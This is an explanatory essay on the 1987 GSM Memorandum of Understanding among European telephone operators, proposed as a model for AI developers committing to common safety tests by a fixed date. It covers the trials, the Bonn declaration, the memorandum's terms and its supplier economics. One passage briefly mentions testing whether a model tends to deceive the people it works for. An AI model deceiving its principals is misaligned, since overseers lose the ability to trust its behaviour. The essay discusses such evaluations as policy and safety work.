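# The 1987 GSM memorandum as a model for AI developers agreeing on safety tests by a fixed date

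## The 1987 GSM memorandum and the proposal to copy it for AI safety tests

European telephone operators signed the GSM Memorandum of Understanding in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. Each promised that its next mobile phone network would follow one common digital standard, called GSM, and would open in 1991.

GSM is named after the Groupe Spécial Mobile, the committee that began work on the standard in 1982. Twenty years after the signing, GSM networks served more than 2.5 billion people in 218 countries and territories, according to *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), an anniversary notice from GSMA, the trade association that grew out of the memorandum.

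Under the proposal to copy the agreement for artificial intelligence, the companies that train the most capable AI models would promise, together and by a fixed date, to test those models for dangerous behaviour in the same way. The precedent is attractive because the operators committed themselves while much of the standard was still unwritten, and the standard then became a worldwide success. But the operators were a very different kind of organisation from AI companies and made a different kind of promise.

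### Car phones before GSM

An operator runs a telephone network and sells calls on it. It buys its radio stations and exchanges from suppliers, which in the 1980s included Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel. A standard is a set of technical specifications that many firms follow so that their equipment works together. Manninen (2002), in *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards*, a history of the Nordic and European mobile systems, writes that a standard aims to make manufacturing possible and to be available for the market to adopt. If engineers finish the specification but nobody builds to it, the standard may achieve only the first aim.

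GSM fixed only a few interfaces, the points where one part of the system connects to another. Suppliers could design what they liked between those points, and an operator could combine parts from different makers. The Commission of the European Communities (1990) explained this in its *Commission Decision of 27 July 1990*, which cleared three suppliers to develop GSM equipment jointly.

Europe had no common mobile phone system in the early 1980s. The Nordic countries opened a shared system, Nordic Mobile Telephony, in 1981. Britain chose TACS, an American design adapted to European radio frequencies, while France, Germany and Italy developed national systems of their own. All of these were analogue, meaning they carried the voice as a continuously varying radio signal instead of as digits. A phone built for one system did not work on another, so drivers lost service when they crossed into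 a country with a different system. The Council of the European Communities (1987) called the systems then in use "largely incompatible" in its *Council Recommendation of 25 June 1987*. Nordic subscribers, however, could already take a phone from one Nordic country to the next, and Ericsson's company history, *All agreed*, notes that they had long taken this for granted.

Fragmentation also kept prices high, since each supplier was building for a small market. In *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication*, Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser (2013) blame fragmentation for the high cost of phones and network equipment and for the small number of customers. They report that even at the end of 1993, Western Europe had only 7.4 million analogue cellular users in a population of more than 300 million, or roughly one person in forty.

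Some of the people who might have fixed this had reasons not to. Philippe Dupuis, who headed the French delegation to the GSM committee, recalls in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that manufacturers at the time, with a few exceptions such as Philips, depended on national markets that operators protected. A common standard would let a French operator buy Swedish equipment, which would benefit the operator but threaten the French manufacturer.

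The European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT), whose members were the national authorities that ran the post and telephones, took up the problem. In 1979 an international conference had opened a new radio band around 900 MHz to mobile services. In June 1982 the Netherlands warned CEPT that its members would soon fill the band with more incompatible systems, and that Europe would then lose its last chance of a common system in the twentieth century. The Nordic administrations backed the Dutch, and CEPT set up the Groupe Spécial Mobile to design the common system.

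CEPT could write a standard but could not make anyone use it. Thomas Haug, the Swedish engineer who chaired the committee for its first ten years, writes in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that unanimity was rare, progress was slow, and adherence to standards was "voluntary (i. e. often poor)". People inside and outside the telephone administrations doubted that the GSM project was realistic. A supplier in the mid-1980s therefore had good reason to expect a fine specification but few orders. The memorandum dealt with the second of Manninen's two aims. It added little to the technical design but made it much more likely that somebody would buy the result.

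### Who signed

Most of the signatories were state bodies. According to Dupuis, operators in 1982 were generally government-owned national monopolies that regulated the market as well as running the network. This was still the usual arrangement outside Britain in 1987. A German operator had no domestic rivals and could not win customers in France, so promising to open the same kind of network in the same year did not put it at a competitive disadvantage to the other signatories.

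Britain was the only clear case of competing operators both signing the memorandum. Cellnet and Racal Vodafone had run rival networks there since January 1985, and by the summer of 1987 they had some 200,000 subscribers between them. On 14 August 1987, in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Pan-European Cellular Radio Operators* (1987), the British government announced that the two would shortly sign. It also promised them equal shares of 400 radio channels reserved for the new system, so that they could enter the commitment "with confidence".

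The operators signed mostly as customers, but Racal, which owned the British signatory Vodafone, also hoped to sell the equipment that the signatories were promising to buy. The Commission's 1990 list of firms offering GSM equipment includes Orbitel, which it describes as a venture of Racal and Plessey.

Accounts differ on how many operators signed the memorandum. Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones*, a chronology that runs to 1996, lists 13 members from 12 areas. Stephen Temple, the British official who led the drafting, writes in *GSM MOU* (2007) that 14 operators committed themselves to buying networks and introducing them by 1991. The trade association GSMA gives 15 members from 13 countries in *Our history*, and Hillebrand and colleagues write of operators from 14 countries.

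Spain's later signature explains most of the spread in the counts. The GSMA's anniversary notice lists twelve countries as signing on 7 September and Spain as signing on 10 September. If Britain supplied two signatories and every other country one, there were 13 signatories from 12 countries on 7 September, which matches Tech Insider's figure, and 14 from 13 countries three days later, which matches Temple's. The fifteenth may have been a ministry that signed beside the operators, since Temple counts operators while the association's history counts "members", and Britain's Department of Trade and Industry already sat on the GSM committee with Cellnet and Vodafone. This is a guess, because the association names countries and not individual signatories. The figure of 14 countries doesn't match any of these counts and could be a mistake for 14 operators. On any of the counts, Cellnet and Vodafone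 appear to be the only two signatories that competed for the same customers.

### Safety evaluations and the companies that run them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Capabilities and tendencies call for different tests. A tester might check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon by asking it hard laboratory questions and grading the answers. To check whether it tends to deceive the people it works for, the tester has to set up a situation in which deception would be advantageous and watch what the model does.

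A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. In December 2026 the leading three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Chinese developers are some months behind, with models that anyone can download. A promise among the three American companies would cover the most capable publicly available models but leave out the Chinese developers, their closest competitors.

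These companies test their models, and each publishes a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a test shows danger. But their results are hard to compare. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly answering each question in a set about dangerous viruses. A company that allows one attempt per question will report a score of about 30%. A company that allows five attempts, and gives credit if any of them is right, will report about 83% for the same model, provided the attempts are independent (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw them in two companies' reports would conclude that one model was far more dangerous than the other.

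Besides the number of attempts, testers decide whether the model may search the web and whether to test the finished product or an earlier version. They also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A model that refuses to answer gets the same low score as one that does not know the answer, so a company that tests with safeguards on may learn little about what the model could do if someone got around them.

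Even the vocabulary for describing safety tests is new. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has published an "initial taxonomy" that sorts safety evaluations in biology by method and subject, and hopes to build a "preliminary consensus" with it. Government bodies are also at an early stage. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, ran a pilot exercise in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested one model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on the same three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), one of which was grade-school mathematics. The institutes wanted to see what goes wrong when several testers try to run the same test, not to learn anything new about the model's safety. They chose about the easiest conditions available, since anyone can download the model and read the questions,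 and the testers had no commercial stake in the score. Rival companies testing unreleased models on secret questions would have none of those advantages.

### The proposal

Under the proposal, several frontier developers would sign one document, each promising to adopt the same testing standard by the same date. The standard would specify which safety evaluations are run, how, and by whom, and what the developer reports. From that date, each signatory would apply the standard to its new frontier models.

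The promise is a pre-competitive commitment, meaning that it covers shared groundwork and leaves the companies free to compete on what they build and what they charge. It would not oblige a company to withhold a model that did badly on the tests, since the company's own safety framework would still govern that decision. The companies could sign before the standard was complete. According to Dupuis, the specifications for the first GSM networks took three years to write and ran to 6,000 pages, and in July 1990 the Commission still described GSM as a system that "does not yet exist".

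No published work appears to propose the 1987 memorandum as a model for AI safety testing, so the comparison is an untested argument with no campaign or draft text behind it. There have been many calls for common tests, though, several of them in the spring of 2024. Campus Technology's *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks* (2024) reports that Anthropic published a long post supporting an industry-wide effort to create a standard process for safety testing. About a week later, the American and British governments signed an agreement to jointly develop tests for the most advanced models, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced plans for "a common approach to AI safety testing". That agreement is also called a Memorandum of Understanding, but it has little else in common with the GSM document, since its signatories are two governments that don't make frontier models.

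A third effort came from organisations that write tests. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, agreed with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore to develop common safety benchmarks for generative AI. BigDATAwire reported that they wanted a baseline that developers, purchasers and policy makers around the world would accept. This resembles the GSM committee's work more than the memorandum, because experts write a specification and hope that the market adopts it. CEPT had worked this way for years, with the results that Haug describes.

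### What the comparison has to settle

The 1987 signatories were mostly equipment buyers in separate countries. Frontier AI developers sell to the same customers, often in the same week, and would be agreeing to test their own products. The equivalent in 1987 would have been Ericsson and Nokia drawing up the memorandum and promising to inspect their own equipment. The choice of signatories may therefore matter more than the wording of the agreement.

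The commitment in the GSM memorandum is also easier to check than the one proposed for AI developers. Anyone with a phone could find out whether a mobile network had opened in 1991, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had run a safety evaluation carelessly, or had run it well and reported the results selectively.

It is also unclear who an AI developer would be making its promise to. The operators made their commitments to one another, but these mattered most to suppliers, who had to decide whether to invest in a system that had no customers yet. Companies that build or run safety tests might be the equivalent for AI, if a firm date would persuade them to invest. The promise could also be aimed at governments or the public, although, unlike the suppliers, neither sells equipment.

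The proposal also depends on whether the developers would keep their promise. CEPT's members had ignored voluntary standards before, yet many of the same organisations built the networks they had promised in Copenhagen. Three competing companies could not copy that success if it depended on state ownership and the absence of rivals, but they might if it came from setting a common date and having other firms' investments depend on the promise.

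## How the GSM agreement was reached between December 1986 and September 1987

Operators could not promise to buy a common system until they had agreed on its design. By the end of 1986 the GSM committee had made progress on the services and the network structure, but it had not chosen the radio method, which lets many phones share one band of frequencies without interfering with each other. Hillebrand and colleagues call this choice the most critical issue in the design. Within nine months the committee tested the candidates and disagreed over the results, four governments settled the disagreement, and the operators signed the memorandum.

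### Six criteria and one set of trials

France and Germany began preparing for the trials in autumn 1984, when they dropped plans for a joint analogue network and committed to the committee's future standard. That November they told the other delegations they would run trials of the two hardest parts of a digital system, the radio link and the compression of speech into few bits. Hillebrand and colleagues write that this news prompted experiments in several other countries, and the committee planned to compare the results at the end of 1986. Italy joined the Franco-German pact in June 1985 and Britain in April 1986. According to Ericsson's *Power politics*, a chapter of the company's history, both joined too late to take part in the research, but the four countries now had a forum of their own.

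It was not obvious that the new system should be digital, because analogue equipment then coped better with radio signals that bounced off buildings and arrived broken up. Britain also had two operators that had just paid for analogue networks. In the recorded interview *Stephen Temple CBE* (Sharpe, 2019), Temple says he asked the technical directors of those operators, Cellnet and Vodafone, what would make them invest in digital equipment so soon. Together they drew up five criteria and a rule that Britain would back the GSM system if it was at least equal to analogue on all five and significantly better on one, and would otherwise withdraw.

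Other delegations suspected Temple of trying to stop digital radio so that he could sell them the British analogue standard, and he recalls "a very big battle" before they accepted the principle. They then added a sixth criterion. Haug lists the six as spectrum efficiency, voice quality, the viability of hand-held phones, the viability of data transmission, the cost of the phone and the cost of the network equipment. Spectrum efficiency is the number of calls that fit into a given slice of the radio band. The hand-held criterion was demanding because most phones at the time were installed in cars and ran on the car's battery. Engineers could judge voice quality by listening, but they had to estimate the cost of the phone because it was not yet in production.

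Under the rule, a digital system that carried twice as many calls but sounded worse than analogue would have failed. But the rule only helped operators choose between digital and analogue. In 1987 the committee had to choose between two digital systems, and the rule could not rank them if both passed.

An Italian colleague gave Temple a different argument for digital, which was that it was neutral. Several countries had an analogue system to defend, and none had a digital one. Temple concluded that people can agree about the longer term more easily than about the near term, when somebody has to lose. (AI developers already have safety tests of their own, so they have no neutral ground of this kind.)

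CNET, the research laboratory of the French telephone administration, ran the field tests in Paris in December 1986 and January 1987. Tech Monitor counted eight competing consortia, and Dupuis says that France and Germany had commissioned four of the prototypes. One team tested all the systems in one place, so no entrant could blame a poor result on a harder test. France is unlikely to have biased the trials it hosted, since most of Europe interpreted the results as evidence against the system France favoured.

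The Norwegian entry went last. Its engineers had measured how signals reflected off the valley walls around a fjord, and had tested in Stockholm to see how the system would behave in a city. Torleiv Maseng, one of the engineers, says in Norwegian SciTech News' *Inventor of the GSM system* that simulated results had already convinced the team it would win. He says the system beat the better-funded French and German entries because it handled reflections best. The committee did not adopt the Norwegian system unchanged, though. In January the committee's radio working party outlined two possible solutions, and Dupuis describes the narrowband one as the work of most of the participants.

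### Narrowband and wideband

The narrowband design divides the radio band into many narrow channels, and phones take turns on each, a method called time division multiple access (TDMA). A GSM channel is 200 kHz wide and carries eight ordinary calls. Each phone sends a burst of a little over half a millisecond, then waits while the other seven send theirs. Its turn comes round more than 200 times a second, so the people talking don't notice the gaps.

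The French equipment maker Alcatel proposed a wideband design developed in Germany. The design spread each signal over a much broader part of the band and used codes to help separate the calls. Dupuis calls it code division in one place and time division in another, so it probably combined the two.

Reflections disrupt a wideband signal less than a narrowband one. When a radio wave reaches a phone by two routes, the copies can cancel out and leave a dead spot. At 900 MHz the wave is about 33 centimetres long, so a dead spot may lie only 15 or 20 centimetres from a place with good reception. A car drives through it in an instant, but a person standing still may be stuck in it. Because the position of a dead spot depends on the frequency, a wideband signal loses only some of its frequencies there, while a narrowband signal may disappear altogether.

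Narrowband engineers answered this with slow frequency hopping, in which the phone changes channel between bursts. If one burst falls into a dead spot, the next will probably get through, and error correction can repair the damage. Hillebrand and colleagues write that hopping made GSM "effectively a wideband system". Temple's side had considered wideband more complicated, but a study persuaded him that complexity mattered little once a design was on a chip, because the price then depended on how many chips the factory made. Neither side had a decisive technical objection to the other's system.

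They disagreed more sharply about ownership. The committee wanted to write its own specification from work that many participants had shared. Alcatel was offering a finished radio technology which, Dupuis says, gave good results but was proprietary "to a significant extent". If the committee had accepted it, every other supplier would have had to build to a rival's design.

### The working assumption at Madeira

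The committee met in Funchal, on the Portuguese island of Madeira, from 16 to 20 February 1987. The delegates agreed that the system would be digital. They disagreed on the radio method, with thirteen delegations supporting narrowband and France and Germany supporting wideband.

The committee could not settle the matter by majority vote because CEPT worked by consensus. In Ericsson's *The first GSM meeting*, Haug admits that this was not the fastest way to get results, but adds that "once we decided something it would actually happen". By his own account, CEPT's general record was worse. Even if a vote had been possible, a European standard without France and Germany would have lost two of its largest markets.

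The delegates did not have much time either. Tech Monitor reported just before the meeting that the committee meant to finish defining the network by September 1987, have a stable design by December and complete the specification by mid-1988. If the engineers had stopped work until the French and West German governments changed their minds, they would have lost three of the seven months before the first of those dates.

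According to Ericsson's *Diplomacy required*, Temple's solution was for the meeting to adopt narrowband as a "working assumption" rather than name a winner. The engineers could then carry on before anyone had formally accepted the choice. This also let the French and German delegates go home without having given in, or, as Haug puts it, they "could save their own skins". The committee also adopted the speech coder, which turns a voice into 13,000 bits a second, as a working assumption.

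In Dupuis's chronology, the committee agreed to continue with two working assumptions, one for each design, whereas Haug and Hillebrand and colleagues mention only narrowband. The French may have needed to describe the outcome as two assumptions. But Dupuis also notes that the radio working party spent March and April refining the narrowband assumption, so even if wideband kept equal status on paper, each detail the engineers added made narrowband harder to abandon.

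The delegates reached a second compromise, over frequency hopping. France wanted it, but most delegates feared its complexity. They agreed that each operator could choose whether its network used hopping, but every phone had to support it, so a phone would still work in any country.

### Germany and France change position

Haug says that in the Franco-German programme, people at the working level preferred narrowband, senior people preferred wideband, and the decision "rested with the politicians". The majority therefore had more need to persuade a few senior people than engineers.

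Germany held a review of the two designs on 24 and 25 February, within a week of the Madeira meeting. Ericsson says the review took place in Darmstadt and resembled a court case. Two teams argued from morning to night while the director-general of the German telephone administration acted as a kind of judge and awarded points. Two Ericsson engineers argued for narrowband at the invitation of Siemens, which had taken no part in the Paris trials but now wanted to back the narrowband side and brought them in as its experts.

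Siemens had a commercial reason for this. After a year of secret talks in a Hamburg hotel, it had agreed to buy thousands of base stations (the fixed radio stations that phones connect to) from Ericsson, resell them to the German administration and later make them under licence. In return, Siemens would support Ericsson in the GSM process. So although the review was a technical argument, one of Germany's largest suppliers already had a way to profit from narrowband. Ericsson presents the story as a triumph for its own engineers, so its account may be slanted. On 17 March the German communications minister announced that Germany would adopt narrowband.

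That left France on its own. Ericsson writes that the British and German ministers tried to help their French counterpart save face by letting him propose a narrowband solution himself, but that the offer failed. Dupuis, however, writes that the French and German administrations made every effort in March and April to join the majority. He lists a meeting with Alcatel in Paris on 18 March and another between the French and German directors-general a week later. The two accounts could both be true if the French administration was willing to change its position and Alcatel was not, and Ericsson attributes the French resistance to Alcatel.

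Alcatel appears to have given way in April. Philippe Glotin, the head of its mobile communications division, attended a seminar in Brussels on 7 and 8 April at which speakers on all sides argued for narrowband. Ericsson's historians say the seminar made it clear that narrowband would go ahead with or without Alcatel. Dupuis records an internal Alcatel meeting in Brussels on 9 April. The directors-general of the four countries met in Bonn two weeks later.

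The majority also accepted some French changes to the design. Östen Mäkitalo, a Swedish engineer, calls them "one or two trivial improvements" that the French submitted for the sake of appearances. One was a punctured error-correcting code. Error-correcting codes add extra bits so that a receiver can repair errors, and puncturing leaves some of them out in a fixed pattern. For example, a code that turns 100 bits into 200 can drop every fourth bit and send 150, which shortens the transmission by a quarter but protects less against errors.

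The other change was to the modulation, the way the phone puts bits onto a radio wave. The committee replaced the Nordic proposal with GMSK, which shifts the frequency smoothly so that less of the signal spills into neighbouring channels. Haug thought this "a small price to pay for European unity". The change may have been more useful than the Nordic engineers acknowledge, because Hillebrand and colleagues write that it allowed a more efficient error-correcting code.

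### The Bonn declaration

The four governments signed a declaration in Bonn on 19 May 1987, which Dupuis calls a "peace treaty". It confirmed narrowband and included an explicit commitment to frequency hopping, which France had asked for so that nobody could quietly drop hopping from the phones later. Dupuis believes that without it a rival technology would soon have overtaken GSM. At Britain's request, the declaration also called for a memorandum of understanding among the operators.

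The Science Museum holds the British copy of the declaration, catalogued as *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*. The catalogue entry describes an agreement that Europe should have a single mobile standard and that network providers in the four countries must cooperate to offer commercial services by 1991. The four governments had therefore adopted the opening date as policy before any operator signed the memorandum.

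Only four governments signed the declaration at Bonn. The museum lists the signatories as Geoffrey Pattie for Britain, R. Panella for Italy, Marcel Roulet for France and Christian Schwarz-Schilling for Germany. Dupuis and the GSMA also refer to ministers from these four countries, and Ingenia's *A spectrum of generations games*, a profile of Temple, describes a "quadripartite agreement". Ericsson's history says the communications ministers of 15 countries, or their representatives, signed at Bonn, but this is almost certainly a mistake. It may come from confusing the signatories with the committee, where 15 delegations had taken sides at Madeira. All 15 agreed once France and Germany changed their positions, and Hillebrand and colleagues do write of a "unanimous agreement" at Bonn.

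### From Bonn to Copenhagen

The committee started writing the detailed specifications at its next meeting, in Brussels in June. On 25 June the Council of the European Communities recommended a coordinated introduction of the new system. This widened the political support from four countries to the Community's twelve members, which did not include Norway, Sweden or Finland.

Temple had worked out the idea of a memorandum in 1986, partly through a misunderstanding. A senior Cabinet Office official wanted a strategy before he would let Margaret Thatcher put GSM on the agenda of the European Council, the meeting of heads of government she was to chair that year. The official meant a diplomatic plan, but Temple thought he meant a grand strategy for mobile phones. While writing it, he concluded that everything depended on the operators, who bought networks before they had any customers.

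Temple drafted the text with his French, German and Italian counterparts, and they invited Haug to join them, which gave the other delegations at least an indirect voice. Temple had made the agreement conditional on signatures from the equivalent of three large operators, and he told Sharpe that the number who signed in Copenhagen was a "pleasant surprise". Hillebrand and colleagues write that the remaining western European operators joined before the end of the year.

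### Where the 38 weeks come from

Popular histories of GSM often say it took 38 weeks to get Europe to back the standard. The figure probably comes from Temple's own writing. Thirty-eight weeks before the signing on 7 September 1987 was 15 December 1986, around the start of the Paris trials. The Madeira meeting was only 29 weeks before the signing, though some accounts name it as the first event of the period.

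| Date | Step | Weeks before Copenhagen | Who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 1986 | Start of the 38 weeks, around the start of the Paris trials | 38 | Engineers |
| 16 February 1987 | Madeira meeting opens | 29 | Committee delegates |
| 17 March | Germany adopts narrowband | 25 | German minister |
| 19 May | Bonn declaration | 16 | Four governments |
| 25 June | Council Recommendation | 11 | Community ministers |
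| 7 September | Memorandum | 0 | Operators |

Thirty-eight weeks is a fair figure for the time between testing the candidates and committing to buy the result, but it leaves out the time needed to produce the candidates. The committee first met in December 1982, almost five years before Copenhagen, and the 38 weeks make up about 15% of that period. Before the 38 weeks began, the delegates had agreed on what the system should do and how to judge it, several countries had paid for working prototypes, and the committee's engineers had been meeting for four years. Dupuis, drawing lessons from the project, advises standards makers to "make friends", because work goes faster among people who know and trust each other. To match this pace, AI developers would need several finished candidate tests on the first day.

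### What needed ministers

Engineers settled most of the design among themselves. They agreed on the criteria, ran the trials, chose digital over analogue, selected the speech coder and reached a compromise on frequency hopping. At Madeira, thirteen delegations favoured narrowband without needing direction from ministers.

In Germany a minister had to intervene because the heads of the state telephone administration had taken a position their own engineers did not share. After the review went against wideband, the minister could change the national position with an announcement. That worked because the state owned the operator, and no minister could give such an instruction to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

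Whether ministers changed the French position is less clear. By Ericsson's account, two ministers tried and failed to persuade a third. Alcatel gave way only after its own executive saw that everyone else would go ahead regardless. This suggests that a determined majority can win over a holdout that expects to be left behind. But a minister still played an indirect part, because Germany's change of side had made that threat credible.

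The engineers on the committee could specify a network, but they could not promise that networks would open by 1991. Telephone administrations had to commit to buying them, and governments controlled the radio frequencies that operators needed. Temple recalls that Ronald Reagan wanted to borrow the frequencies set aside for GSM, and that Pattie refused even though Reagan had influence with Thatcher. Dupuis is less impressed by politicians. He says the European Commission supported a single standard, but its experts doubted that the committee would ever reach a consensus and questioned whether a digital system was feasible.

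## What the operators promised and why suppliers believed them

By the summer of 1987 equipment suppliers expected a common radio standard but had no orders for it. The memorandum committed the operators to the standard and to an opening date. According to Ericsson's company history, the commitment to the standard "created a market that enabled the industry to plan its investments" and the date gave the industry momentum. Without a date, a supplier that knew the standard could sensibly have waited to see whether anyone ordered, while a date with no common standard would have left it designing for one country at a time.

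The operators had time to consider the wording. Manninen writes that the delegates at Madeira already had a draft in February, seven months before the signing. Both his list of signatories and the *GSM Case Study*, a history by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), name 14 operators from 13 countries and a fifteenth signatory, Britain's Department of Trade and Industry.

### The terms

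The operators made few firm commitments. On Manninen's reading, a signatory had to open a commercial service in 1991, build it to the interfaces the GSM committee had defined, and provide international roaming, which lets subscribers use their phones on foreign networks. It also had to help set up an organisation of signatories and support further work on the standard. The objectives for the network itself were "very broad".

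The opening date was less exact than it looks. The memorandum included an action plan, but the signatories fixed its dates only afterwards, and each operator could decide whether to run the trial phases. The later schedule called for experimental networks in 1989, equipment tests from March 1990 and commercial opening in July 1991. Ericsson's *Run-up to the GSM premiere* attributes the choice of 1 July to the European Community, while Manninen attributes it to the Community and the signatories together. The Community's Recommendation of June 1987 gives only the year. Manninen adds that nobody had defined what level of service counted as opening, so an operator could have switched on a few base stations in one city and called its network open.

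Roaming required operators to agree on more than radio technology. When a German subscriber's phone rings in Milan, the Italian operator has to recognise the number, check it with the German operator and later claim payment for the call. According to Ericsson's history, the matters the signatories agreed to coordinate included numbering, traffic control, the introduction of new services, tariff principles and settlement (payments between operators).

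The operators gave up their choice of technology but kept control of their prices. In Ericsson's *Shift of power*, a participant named Beijer recalls that the signatories' group soon limited its work on tariffs to supplying data that operators could use to design their own. The group took its roaming agreements and its method of charging between operators from the Nordic system, where both already worked.

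The purchasing clause, Article 8, was the most ambitious and probably the least useful. It committed operators to encourage "a strong competitive European industrial manufacturing base" for the new equipment. They also had to comply with the GATT, the trade agreement that limited discrimination against foreign goods, and find the most cost-effective solution for themselves. Manninen thinks these aims contradicted each other. An operator with a cheap offer from an American company could have cited Article 8 to justify either accepting or refusing it. He also sees little commitment in the clauses on promoting GSM outside Europe, since a signatory could satisfy them just by expressing support.

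The new organisation held plenary meetings from the autumn of 1987. Its chairman changed every six months, and Dupuis held the post for half of 1988. It had expert groups on billing, marketing, roaming and technical compatibility. Manninen found no serious conflict between the organisation and the committee, partly because mostly the same people sat on both.

### No penalty for missing the date

Manninen writes that the operators committed themselves without "legal sanctions" and that signing "did not require much" in practice. The memorandum set no penalty for a late operator, though a lawyer might still argue over whether it was a contract. None of the commitments Manninen lists stopped an operator from investing in a rival technology before GSM opened. Italy and Spain both signed the memorandum and opened analogue TACS networks in 1990, a year before they were due to open GSM.

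Operators that were late did not lose their place in the organisation either. Most signatories missed the 1991 deadline, yet by 1993 the organisation had grown to 70 members from 48 countries, according to the ITU.

Suppliers had to spend heavily before they sold anything. Orbitel, the British equipment maker, estimated that developing the software took 200 person-years for a mobile exchange, 180 for the controller that manages a group of base stations, 50 for the base station and 35 for the phone. A company that wanted to offer the whole system needed about 465 person-years of work. Nokia reckoned in February 1991 that phone makers would make no profit before 1993, more than five years after the signing in Copenhagen.

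The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 July 1990* (1990) names AEG, Alcatel and Nokia as three suppliers sharing the burden of developing GSM equipment. Alcatel had defended its own wideband design until April 1987 and was now helping to pay for the system chosen instead. The decision's description of the telephone system starts with the signatories' agreement, in the memorandum, to introduce the new service in their countries. The Commission evidently treated this promise as a fact about the market, although it was unenforceable.

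### Why Temple wanted three large markets

Temple's reasoning started from the price of chips. A chip costs the same to design however many are made, so the chip cost of each phone is roughly the design cost divided by the number of phones, plus the cost of making a set of chips for one phone. Suppose the design costs £20 million and each set costs £30 to make. The chips then cost £430 a phone if suppliers sell 50,000 phones, but only £50 if they sell a million.

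He told Sharpe that he wanted volumes of around a million a year, which would bring the price of a phone down to about £200. The hand-held phone he had bought for himself at the ministry had cost £2,000. No single country could provide that volume. Even if all of Britain's 200,000 or so subscribers had bought a new phone in the same year, sales would have reached only a fifth of it.

Temple did not believe that a market could start small and ever reach such economies of scale, so he thought the large countries had to start together. But his book *Casting the Nets*, from which Sharpe reads to him, describes the national markets as "all out of phase". Some operators had just paid for analogue networks and others were running out of capacity. Left to themselves, they would have bought digital equipment in different years, and each supplier would have faced a series of small markets.

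Temple concluded that at least three large countries, or the equivalent, had to commit. He wrote this into the memorandum as an entry threshold, meaning that the agreement would take effect only when enough parties had signed.

Manninen reports that the memorandum needed 30 votes to become valid, with each country's votes weighted under an earlier European agreement on telecommunications standards. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had 40 votes between them, the other members of the Community had 36, and five countries outside it had 19. The Community figures match the weights in its Council of Ministers, where each of the four large countries had ten votes, so three large countries together had exactly the 30 votes needed.

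This arithmetic was politically useful because none of the four large countries could block the agreement alone, so France, the last to give up wideband, had no veto. The five countries outside the Community could not have brought the agreement into force by themselves. The eight smaller Community members could have done so if nearly all of them had signed, which is presumably what Temple meant by "the equivalent". All four large countries signed, and their votes alone exceeded the threshold by ten.

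Because the memorandum took effect only once the threshold was met, no operator risked being the only buyer of an expensive new system. Suppliers could also infer that if the memorandum was in force, the market was large enough to be worth designing chips for.

### From promise to purchase contracts

The signatories turned the promise into orders within about a year. To invite bids, they needed specifications detailed enough for suppliers to price, and identical in every country so that the networks would work together. According to Hillebrand and colleagues, the GSM committee and the signatories' organisation picked out the parts of the standard that suppliers needed to develop and sell equipment. The committee had finished this first set, about 3,000 pages, by early 1988.

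The operators held their coordinated tenders in the second and third quarters of 1988 and signed ten contracts that autumn. Hillebrand and colleagues call this the "point of no return". The standard was still far from complete. The first set of specifications was about half as long as the 6,000 pages that Dupuis gives for the first networks. The first full version was frozen in 1990, according to a chronology from 3GPP (2007), which later took over the standard.

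Suppliers could bid on an unfinished standard partly because they were helping to write it. From 1987 the committee's groups admitted engineers from manufacturers as members of the operators' delegations. Ericsson or Siemens could therefore see which parts were still likely to change, and argue for designs they knew how to build.

Temple told Sharpe that once the operators had signed in Copenhagen, none of them could act alone, because all the others were moving together. Before the autumn of 1988, an operator that went back on the memorandum would have embarrassed itself in front of its neighbours. Once operators signed commercial contracts that autumn, one that backed out would also have had to deal with a supplier that held a signed order and had engineers working on it. Suppliers therefore had to rely on the memorandum alone for only about twelve months.

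Suppliers also had market forecasts. In 1988 a consultancy told the European Community to expect 10 million GSM subscribers by 1998 and 15 million by 2000, when phone sales would be worth almost 1.5 billion ecu a year (the ecu was the forerunner of the euro). Those figures put the volumes Temple wanted within reach. Manninen shows that the forecast was about fifteen times too low, but it was the one suppliers had when they decided whether to invest. The same study warned, with little publicity, that among the countries that had or were planning analogue networks in the same band, only Britain and Switzerland expected to run short of capacity as early as 1992, which meant that many operators had promised to buy a network before they needed one.

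The promise of orders persuaded suppliers to invest but not to give up their patents. The owner of a patent on an essential part of the system could charge everyone else for using it or refuse to let them use it, and the operators tried to use the joint purchase to solve this problem. Under a British plan, operators and suppliers would join a club that shared patents on agreed terms, and only its members could supply equipment. Manufacturers objected to purchase terms that put the whole risk of patent claims on them, and Manninen thinks resistance from Motorola, the American supplier, probably ended the scheme. The manufacturers then licensed patents to one another. Temple concedes that the memorandum did not entirely succeed in giving every company equal patent terms.

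### What governments added

An operator cannot open a radio network without frequencies. On 25 June 1987, ten weeks before the operators signed the memorandum in Copenhagen, the Council of the European Communities (1987) adopted Directive 87/372, which required member states to reserve two bands, 905–914 MHz and 950–959 MHz, for the new system by 1 January 1991. Phones would transmit in one band and receive in the other, and the pair had room for about 45 GSM channels of eight calls each, compared with 124 in the full band. Governments also had to plan for GSM to take over the rest of the band as demand grew.

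The reservation's exclusivity mattered as much as its size. CEPT had earmarked the full band for a European system in 1982, but several countries had since put analogue networks in part of it. A directive binds member states to achieve its result, so a government in the Community could no longer assign the reserved part to an analogue operator. In 1994 CEPT gave the commercial reason for settling frequencies early, explaining that "manufacturers and operators must be given the confidence" to invest.

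Recommendation 87/371, which the Council of the European Communities adopted on the same day, was not binding. It asked governments to inform the Commission each year of the measures they had taken and the problems they had met. It also asked telephone administrations to start service by 1991, and to cover major cities by 1993 and the main routes between them by 1995. The memorandum had no comparable coverage targets, so these targets gave suppliers a rough idea of how fast orders would grow after the first year.

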